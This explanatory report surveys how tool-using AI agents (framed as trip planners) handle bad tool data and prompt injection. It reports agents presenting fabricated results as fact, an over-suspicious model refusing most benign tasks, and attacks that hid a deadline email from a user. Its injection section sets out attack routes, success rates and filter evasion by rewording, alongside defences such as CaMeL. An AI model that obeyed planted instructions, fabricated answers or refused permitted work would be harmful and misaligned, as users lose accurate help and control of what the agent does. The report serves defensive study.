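DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at helping people but failed to recognise almost half of the impossible requests. Kimi K2 was better at recognising impossible requests but worse at helping people. A model that rejected every request would score 100 in the third column, so a high score there means little unless the other two scores are also high.

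The ranking depends heavily on how much TravelBench's impossible requests count. They make up 9% of the benchmark but a third of the average score. If every request counted equally, DeepSeek-V3.2 would come first with about 80 points, and Qwen-Plus would have about 74. Some of these requests are impossible only in this test. For example, agents can't answer questions about current traffic because TravelBench has no traffic tool.

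### Needs that users leave unstated

*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents can work out a user's unstated needs from the earlier conversation, the user's profile, and the time and place. For example, a user who has just arrived by train might search for a hospital near the station and then ask, "How can I get there?" A driving route answers the question but is useless to someone without a car.

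They collected 500 cases from anonymised map-service records. For each one, they used what the user did before and after the request to reconstruct what the person had wanted. They then compared this with the words of the request to find the needs the user hadn't mentioned, and kept only those that an agent could have inferred before replying. Some are hard constraints, such as having no car, which a reply either respects or breaks. Others are preferences that it can satisfy in part. Each need i has a weight wᵢ, based on the user's habits and the current situation, and the reply gets a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 for it. The score for unstated needs is

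U = (sum of wᵢ × cᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

The main score is U multiplied by the share of stated needs that the reply meets. Suppose the lack of a car has a weight of 0.6 and a preference for short walks has 0.2. A driving route that stops at the hospital door scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so U is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The main score is also only 0.25, even though the reply meets every stated need.

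These are the results for five of the 12 models, with their reasoning mode switched off:

| Model | Stated needs met | Unstated needs met | Facts that match tool results | Tool selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 92.7% | 67.4% | 89.6% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 71.7% | 90.8% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.9% | 70.2% | 89.3% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 53.8% | 96.5% | 40.9% |
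| Qwen3-30B | 60.8% | 36.4% | 92.1% | 28.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most faithful to its tool results but still missed almost half of users' unstated needs.

No model reached 50% for tool selection, but the measure is strict. It divides the number of tools that both the agent and the reference used by the number that either used, so an agent that calls both required tools and two unnecessary ones gets 50%. The models seldom opened the user's profile, which is more revealing than their low scores. They tended to ask the user instead, and took more turns than a human expert typically would.

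Bai and colleagues call their main score the probability that a user would accept the reply, but no real users accepted or rejected these replies. People's next actions are also imperfect evidence of what they wanted, since they could choose only from what the app offered. GPT-5.3 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the models tested, so small differences between it and the other models don't mean much.

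### Plans that depend on local knowledge

People planning a day out also read what others have posted. The benchmark *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) combines map data for about ten square kilometres of a city with roughly 200,000 posts and comments from the social network RedNote. In one example, a user driving to meet a friend wants to stop somewhere with short-legged dogs to play with and at a popular lakeside sunset spot. The user wants to visit both while they are open and drive as little as possible. The agent can get the opening hours from the map data, but it has to search the posts to find out where the dogs are.

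The 667 requests are synthetic, and each has one reference answer that the researchers checked by hand. To pass, an agent must choose the right places in the right order and also satisfy the conditions that a fixed rule can't check, as rated by three judge models. These are the average pass rates of the ten models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Task | One lookup | Several lookups | Several lookups and extra constraints |
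|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts about places | 96% | 79% | 75% |
| Finding places nearby | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Choosing stops along a route | 96% | 30% | 24% |
| Designing a trip | – | 56% | 17% |
| All tasks | 89% | 58% | 40% |

The average includes some small models, but the best models also struggled with the hardest trips. GPT-5.4 passed 28.6% of those, the highest score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 25.7%. The test is harsher than real life because a user might be happy with a different pair of stops, but its synthetic requests also make it easier, since they tend to state conditions that a real user would leave unsaid.

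Malformed calls were again rare. Most failed calls were searches that were too broad or looked for the wrong thing. On the hardest tasks, agents found only 65% of the information they needed, even though they used about ten times as many tokens as on single lookups.

Longer searches didn't reliably lead to better plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fewest tokens, an average of 56,500 per request, and often stopped before it had enough information. It passed only 14.3% of the hardest trips. Of the open models, Qwen3.5-27B used 191,200 tokens and passed 11.4%, while GLM-5.1 used 75,200 and passed 25.7%.

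## How do wrong data and wrong calls end up in the answer?

The *MobilityBench* results showed that an agent can write valid tool calls and still give a wrong answer. An error can enter before the first call, in a call's arguments, in the returned data, or in the sentence the user reads. Some errors produce a message that gives the agent a chance to try again, but many produce none, and the wrong answer then looks just like a correct one.

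### Missing and mistaken calls

The first thing that can go wrong is that the model makes no tool call. A model that has read about the Oregon coast may answer that the drive to Port Ansel takes about ninety minutes, or even make up a tool result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures such inventions in runs without any tool call and relates them to the design of the software around the model. No tool has failed, so there is no error message, but code can check the host's log and hold back any current driving time if the log shows no route call for it.

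A call with a wrong argument produces an error only if the argument breaks one of the tool's rules. When the forecast tool couldn't find "Lisbon", the error gave the agent a reason to try "Lisboa". If the tool had chosen Lisbon, Ohio, with no warning, the agent would have received a valid forecast for the wrong place. Similarly, a weather tool may reject a request for last Friday, but it will return a forecast for next Friday even if the user is leaving today.

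Range checks catch some of these mistakes. If the agent looks up Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon, a line of code can reject the starting point because it is more than 4,000 km from the coast the user wants to reach by six. If a November temperature of 41°F in Port Ansel is misread as 41°C, a limit of 35°C would catch the error. The same limit would miss a frosty 28°F misread as a hot 28°C, so the agent has to keep the unit with the number.

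A range check can't distinguish between two towns with the same name that are both an hour away. If it isn't clear from the conversation which one the user means, the agent should ask, since the user can answer quickly.

### Failed and incomplete results

Researchers make tools fail on purpose, a method called *fault injection*, to see how agents respond. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that involved files, databases and a local web server. In each of 2,100 runs, they introduced one of nine faults, such as a timeout, denied access or a reply with some of the data missing. Every task could still be completed despite the fault. A judge model compared the agent's final answer with the known correct answer.

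| Model | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many confident wrong answers. Confident wrong answers matter more than admitted failures, because a user who knows the model has failed can do something about it, such as opening a map app.

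The results also varied greatly with the kind of fault. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs and stated a wrong answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned incomplete data, they stated a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half of a sales table, added up that half and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A trip planner would make the same mistake if it asked for the chance of rain at twelve beaches, received six forecasts, and recommended the driest of the six as the driest of all. The true rate for incomplete data is probably higher than 38.3%, since the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

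In a second experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changed only the reply:

| Reply from the tool | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| A valid reply with nothing in it | 55.6% | 19.8% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong answers 25% of the time when data was incomplete, and never when it was told explicitly that data was missing. An empty field in a traffic reply might mean that there is no delay, that no vehicle has reported from that road, or that the connection dropped halfway. Developers can have software between the service and the model replace the blank with "no traffic data for this road", which the model is less likely to read as a clear road.

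Even with the explicit statement, 16% of answers were wrong. A model that gets no forecast for Port Ansel may rely on the coast's usually wet November weather and write that this evening will be wet.

Incomplete data does more damage because agents rarely question it. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*. Their simplest remedy was to instruct the agent to report missing data and never invent a value. This cut wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but didn't help with incomplete data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

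Their stronger remedy used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the run once an error had appeared, and code to check the final answer against the tool results. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and confident wrong ones fell to 10.8%, with 6.4 extra model calls per run. But with incomplete data, wrong answers fell only to 32.1%. If only half a table arrives, a total computed from that half still matches the tool result, so the code detects no error. For the beaches, simply checking that all twelve requested forecasts had arrived would work better.

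### Plausible wrong values

A tool's reply can also be complete, well-formed and wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared this case with visible errors on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, some of them about booking travel or controlling a car. It tested six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In a faulted run, one tool call timed out, named a tool that no longer existed, failed because an argument had been renamed, or returned a false value, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

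A judge model then read what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem:

| Result of the call | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

The last row makes the middle one less impressive. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 normal-looking results are wrong. At the rates in the table, the agent would question 29 of the wrong results and 255 of the 950 correct ones. Only about one suspicion in ten would be justified, so a trip planner that consulted the user every time would be too annoying to use.

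Kraishan also tried instructing the two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no difference, as they questioned 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. A short warning did help in *Tools Fail*, a 2024 study that Kraishan discusses, but the models in that study only had to judge a single result on request. Noticing a bad number in the middle of a long task may be harder. Training has worked for visible errors. According to Kraishan, the 2025 project PALADIN trained agents on failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

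It is unclear whether reasoning helps. Kraishan found that reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but Kaynar and colleagues found that removing an agent's written reasoning raised the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 25.6%. These results may be compatible, because Kaynar and colleagues changed only the written reasoning in each agent, whereas Kraishan compared different models and counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote about it.

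Most of Kraishan's faults hardly changed the final state of the simulated services. Two runs without a fault ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a false value matched a run without a fault 60.4% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly lowered this figure, to 39.9%. But this measure wouldn't detect a false driving time that an agent merely passes on to the user, because that changes nothing in a booking system.

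*SSCBench* (2026) points out another problem with such tests. Two runs with the same planted error can test different things, because a later tool call may show the agent the true value in time, too late, or not at all. Kraishan's faults occurred once, and a second call would have returned the right value. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs, incomplete data stayed incomplete however often the agent asked. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, although incomplete data caused the most confident wrong answers for all four of Kaynar and colleagues' agents.

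Any of these agents would have difficulty detecting the error in the coast trip's ninety-minute estimate. With the jam, the drive takes 130 minutes, so the estimate is 31% too low, which is within the range of Kraishan's false numbers. A range check would accept it, because driving 130 km in ninety minutes requires averaging 87 km/h, a normal speed on a good road. A second source, such as the routing interface that returns both live and historical durations, would reveal the problem.

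### Tools that behave in undocumented ways

The route tool's answer of ninety minutes was technically correct, because the tool leaves out traffic by default. Only the tool's description mentions this default. Many tools have worse descriptions. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, published in February 2026, agents had to use tools whose documentation omitted what the tools did, what arguments they took or when they worked well.

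The paper's remedy, ToolObserver, revises poor tool documentation through trial and error. The agent attempts a task with the existing tool descriptions, and an editor model rewrites them based on the agent's trajectory. This repeats with the new descriptions until they stop changing or the process reaches a limit.

This worked well for simple functions. When the descriptions left out the arguments, OpenAI's models at first completed no tasks, because they kept calling the tools without arguments. After a few rounds of trial they completed 86%, compared with 95% when they had the full documentation. In a harder chess task, GPT-5 had to choose among four chess programs, each good at one stage of the game. It picked the best one 23.5% of the time before the trials, 40.1% after them and 64.4% with full documentation. On difficult web research with specialised search tools, trial raised its accuracy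 only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with full documentation.

One likely reason for the difference is that a function called without its arguments fails at once. A chess program that is weak in the endgame still returns a legal move, and a search tool for the wrong subject still returns documents. The tasks differ in other ways too, but trial helped less with chess and search even though the editor could see how the practice games ended and what the right answers were. It had no such information for the simple functions.

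A developer could try the same method on the route tool by having an agent request one rush-hour drive twice, with and without the traffic option. The two durations would differ, and the editor could add that difference to the tool's description. To learn which duration is more accurate, the editor would also need to know how long the drive actually took.

### A stale map

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drove home from a children's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, through a neighbourhood he didn't know well. According to a lawsuit by his widow, Alicia Paxson, Google Maps directed him across a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. His car fell about 20 feet into a creek, where he drowned. No language model was involved, but an agent that requested a route from the same map would have received the route across the bridge as a normal result, with a distance, a duration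 and no error.

In September 2023, Alicia Paxson sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the people and companies she holds responsible for the bridge. She alleges that a resident reported the collapse through Google's "Suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 and again that November, and that Google did nothing. She also alleges that Google Maps still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, six months after the death. WCNC Charlotte, a local television station, compared screenshots and found that MapQuest showed a break in the road where Google Maps showed none.

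The map may also not have been the main cause. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge, and the highway patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained it and that the original developer's company had dissolved (Fortune, 2023). Barricades normally blocked the way but had been removed after vandals damaged them, the patrol told Mahoning Matters, a news site. Google was still reviewing the suit a week after the filing (Gilbert, 2023, *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow*). These reports predate any ruling on whether Google was at fault.

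Timestamps are the usual way to catch stale data, and they work for a café's opening hours, where the date can show that somebody last confirmed them two years ago. For a road, the useful date is when someone last checked that stretch, not when the map was last released. In Hickory, the release date would have looked reassuringly recent every year from 2013 on.

Checking a second source would have helped more here. If an agent had requested the route from two providers and only one had the break in its data, that provider would have returned a longer drive, and the difference would have been a reason to warn the user. This check fails if both providers bought the same road data.

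According to the lawsuit, Google could also have seen from its own traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. An agent can apply a weaker version of this idea by treating a road without traffic measurements as unknown. On a dark night in an unfamiliar place, it might then prefer a slightly slower road that other cars are using.

### When a tool contradicts the model's memory

A model's memory is also a second source, and the model can consult it without another tool call. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) explains that memory and tool output may disagree because the tool's data is out of date or wrong, or because the model used the tool badly. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, had already examined such conflicts with retrieved documents. It altered facts in the documents by various amounts and recorded when models stuck to their own answers.

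Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested it with tools. They first asked small open models 542 factual questions without tools, to find out which answers each model already knew. They then asked again and supplied a tool result that they knew to be right or wrong. These are the ranges for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Model's first answer | Tool result | What the model did | How often |
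|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept its right answer | 6.5–17.1% |
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the tool's answer | 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0% |

The models followed the tool almost regardless of whether it was right. Of 120 answers that repeated a wrong tool result, none mentioned that the model had first given a different answer. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its right answers only slightly more often, 21% of the time.

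Should a model simply trust the tool, then? Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, the model's memory is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Always trusting the tool gives 90% correct answers and always trusting memory gives 60%. A model that could always tell which of the two was right would reach

1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96

because it would fail only when both were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the four small models at keeping right answers, switched to a correct tool result 93.1% of the time and kept its own right answer 17.1% of the time. If it is always right when the two sources agree on the right answer, its total would be

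0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.171 = 0.885

That is slightly worse than always accepting the tool's output, because the model loses more by occasionally rejecting correct results than it gains by occasionally rejecting wrong ones.

These proportions depend on the subject. A model has no memory of this afternoon's traffic, so it would get a live driving time right only by luck and should use the tool's figure. Its memory is much more reliable for facts that rarely change. The model can use those facts to catch a lookup that places the coastal town of Port Ansel in the desert, or one that reports 41°C there in November, when the town has never been that hot.

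Warning the model about unreliable tools tends to make it distrust all of them. Varlamov and colleagues found that such a warning made Llama-3.1-8B keep its right answers 13 percentage points more often, but follow correct tools 7 points less often. When a tool failed outright and the model should have declined to answer, the warning made it decline 61 points less often. Further training with good and bad examples improved two of the four models without making them reject correct results. The other two either didn't improve or became warier of tools in general.

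A disagreement is probably most useful as a signal to check again. The model can repeat the lookup with a fuller address, try a second provider, or tell the user about the conflict. Two people judged 100 such conflicts for the study and generally preferred answers that mentioned the disagreement to those that gave only one side.

### Correct data, wrong answer

The model can misreport the results even when they are all correct. On the drive with the jam, the forecasts were a 10% chance of rain for the foothills at five o'clock and 60% for Port Ansel at 6:25. A model that writes "You'll arrive at 6:25, with a 10% chance of rain" has copied both figures from the results, but the 10% is the forecast for the foothills, not Port Ansel. Again, there is no error message, and the log of tool calls shows nothing wrong.

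The code in Kaynar and colleagues' monitor wouldn't catch this, because it rejected an answer only if none of its main figures appeared in any tool result, or if a total, count or average didn't match the retrieved data. A stricter check would record the place, the hour and the unit for every figure and compare all of them with the sentence. That is difficult with free text, which is another reason to have code insert the figures.

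### Errors over several steps

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. Ten steps at 97% each give

0.97¹⁰ = 0.74

so about one task in four fails. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, each step goes wrong only 1.5% of the time, and the result is

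0.985¹⁰ = 0.86

Developers often use this calculation to argue that long tasks are hopeless or that checks are worthwhile. The argument for checks is sound, but the assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. If ten steps each fail 3% of the time, the success rate could be anywhere from 70%, if no run contains more than one error, to 97%, if all the errors fall in the same 3% of runs. The 74% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

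Errors tend to occur together in the same runs. An agent that picks the wrong café gets the wrong route, arrival time and forecast, while one that understands the question tends to get every step right. Google's tests of its geospatial agent fit this pattern. With only basic tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 51.6 on questions that needed one type of tool and 29.4 on those that needed four. If errors at each step were independent, the four-tool score would have been about 7 (0.516⁴). With the specialised tools, it scored 84.0 on the four-tool questions, close to its 86.0 across all questions. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit and the questions came from few templates.

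The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally easy to repair. Suppose half of an agent's errors produce an error message, and the agent repairs all of those and none of the others. Its failure rate over ten steps falls from 26% to 14%, but every remaining failure is caused by an error without a message. A developer who looked only for unresolved error messages would therefore conclude that the agent never fails.

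## What if someone plants instructions or false facts in the data?

Strangers write much of the data that an agent reads, and some of them may want to mislead it. A review of the Gull Rock Café, for example, could contain an instruction for AI agents to send the user's location to a stranger. It could also falsely claim that the café has closed, to help a rival. An attacker uses an instruction to change what the agent does, and a false claim to change the information it bases its answer on.

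*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in data. Developers have become much better at resisting it since 2025, but most of their defences don't stop false claims, which can mislead an agent without giving it instructions.

### How instructions get in

A language model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens. The host puts markers around the user's question and around a tool result, but the model learns only from training to treat them differently, and it sometimes fails to. Because the user's task and the content from strangers share one prompt, the model may follow instructions in either (Dongol, 2026, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*).

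The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate input for data.

AI travel agents read many kinds of text that outsiders can write. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hotel description containing an instruction to book the expensive suite. A calendar invitation can hide an instruction in small white type that a person overlooks but a model reads. A product review can include an instruction to recommend a competitor.

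Attackers can also plant instructions in tool descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) studies this attack, called *tool description poisoning*. The descriptions are usually in the context from the start, so a planted instruction could affect the agent even if it never calls the tool. Google writes the descriptions of its map tools, but an agent that also connects to an unknown company's parking server reads that company's descriptions too.

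### 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes to find out how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

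Each participant could edit one piece of data that the agent was about to read, such as an email or a web page. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, a planted marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user saw an ordinary list of emails.

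The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.82%) than against those that operated a computer screen (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%).

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded less often on Kimi, at 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. When they reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had succeeded against Opus worked 44 to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

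All 13 models are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### From attempts to breaches

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt doesn't mean that a deployed agent has a 0.5% chance of a breach. An attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

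1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, that is 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports how often attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface, citing the system card, a safety document Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would put the chance of a breach at 86% after ten attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly in some of the tested situations and almost never in others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the extra safeguards.

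Attackers in the competition could also read the agent's conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Someone who plants text in a café review has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

How often an agent meets an attack matters as well. Suppose a trip planner reads 1,000 reviews a day for one user, one review in 10,000 contains an attack, and 0.5% of attacks work. The expected number of breaches per day is

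1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.005 = 0.0005

or one every five and a half years. A company with 100,000 such users would have 50 a day. The harm from each would depend on the agent's tools, since an agent that can only look up forecasts has no way to send anybody money.

### LivePI

In *LivePI*, published in May 2026, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban tested a running agent instead of prepared conversations. They installed OpenClaw, a popular agent program, on a rented server and gave it working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. They then ran the same 169 attacks with each of five models. The table shows how many attacks succeeded by each route.

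| Route | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

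The first row shows a mistake in the software around the model. OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user, so the models had little to indicate that they came from someone else. Of the 18 successful attacks on Opus, 15 came through group chats. Without the group-chat attacks, the success rate against Opus would fall from 10.7% to 1.9%. A trip planner in a family's group chat could have the same flaw, and a better model wouldn't necessarily fix it.

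### The developers' own figures

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models 2.94 to 3.77% of the time. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported large improvements on several tests:

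| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |

The three results in the middle column differ widely, even though they are for the same model. The message board test was deliberately hard, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised it to provoke bad behaviour. The automated attacks came from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI also uses in training, so the first row may partly show how well the model learned to resist that attacker. Gray Swan's test is better evidence, because people outside OpenAI wrote the attacks. An 8.5% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts is still too high for an agent that can spend money unsupervised.

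### Training and filtering

Developers train a model to resist injected instructions by generating attacks and rewarding the model for completing the user's task without obeying them. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to write the attacks because human testers can't produce enough. One type of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training a model to resist injection adds no work when the agent runs, but the protection may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Meta's SecAlign model, which is trained this way, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with fixed attacks, and 1.9% of the attacks succeeded. On the more open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), it completed 53.4%, and attacks succeeded more than four times as often.

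A trained model may also become too suspicious. In one adapted version of the AgentDojo benchmark, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack. It may have recognised a well-known security test, in which case it would refuse less often in real use.

A *filter* is a separate program that checks incoming text and removes or flags anything resembling an injection. Filters are easy to add, but an attacker can reword an instruction until it passes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewording with a language model that was told only whether each version had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, which would have made the agent look safe to a developer who tested nothing else, but 28.0% of the reworded attacks got through.

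Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. If a user asks for a table for two at 6:30, a planted instruction to buy a gift card has nothing to do with the task. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever the restaurant's email says, the agent has to follow instructions in the email, and a planted one looks much like the rest.

Zhao and colleagues combined a filter with rules that checked every tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped all the LivePI attacks. Of 899 tool calls from ordinary work, the rules blocked one and sent eight to a person for review. But they wrote seven of the rules for the accounts and settings that these attacks targeted, and they didn't test attackers who adapted to the defense.

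### CaMeL, step by step

Training and filtering both depend on a model or program recognising an attack. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CaMeL, in 2025.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether the Gull Rock Café is quiet and, if so, to invite the user's sister. In simplified form, CaMeL would run a program like this:

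```python
reviews = get_reviews("Gull Rock Café")
quiet = reader("Is this café quiet? Yes or no.", reviews)
if quiet == "yes":
    send_message(to=sister, text="Dinner at the Gull Rock Café?")
```

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes the program. It never reads the reviews.
2. An *interpreter*, the software that runs the program, fetches the reviews. It stores them in a variable and records where they came from.
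3. The reader, a second model with no tools, answers the question about the reviews. It may obey a planted instruction, but all it can do is return an answer.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the origin of every argument against the developer's rules. A rule might require that the recipient come from the user and not from a review.

An instruction planted in a review to message a stranger now fails, because the program sends only one message, to a fixed recipient. The attacker would have more influence if the program put a summary of the reviews into the message, since a planted instruction could change that summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same weakness in a plan that reads a calendar and emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. The email goes to the right person, but a planted calendar entry can change its contents.

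Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They used only the separation between the two models, without the rules in step 4. These are the shares of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
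| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The benefit is largest for the two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, but the attacks were fixed, and a determined attacker would adapt them.

The few attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. The first agent kept a planted instruction safely in a variable, then pasted that variable into its request to a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. A trip planner could make this mistake if its research agent sent a summary of reviews to its booking agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack succeeded after that.

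CaMeL's planning model reads the tool descriptions, so it would also read an instruction planted in one. The defence in *Think Twice Before You Act* is designed for this attack and plans in isolation, but it makes agents take about 3.7 times as long.

### What the separation costs

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On a benchmark of professional tasks without attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival defence and compares it with an adapted version of CaMeL. The adapted CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

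*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a more favorable result, with CaMeL performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Which model was used and how well the tools were documented may explain much of the difference. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and adapt, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for results it will never see, so it needs to know their exact format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

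Like other agents that follow a fixed plan, CaMeL can handle a surprise, such as a closed café, only if its program already includes a step for it.

CaMeL is also slow and expensive. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with CaMeL and 11 without it on one model, and 105 and 14 seconds on another. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. A two-minute wait may be acceptable for someone planning a holiday, but not for a driver asking about the next exit.

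### Taking tools away

A simpler defence lets the agent read anything but then removes the tools that could do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the underlying principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In a trip planner, the host could disable messaging and booking as soon as the first review arrives, but still let the agent look up routes and forecasts.

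Dongol used proof-checking software to show that if, by the agent's first read of untrusted data, the host has permanently removed every tool an injection could call, then a planted instruction can't leak anything the agent's normal plan wouldn't have disclosed. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the timing of the model's compliance doesn't depend on the private data. It covers information leaks but not other harmful actions.

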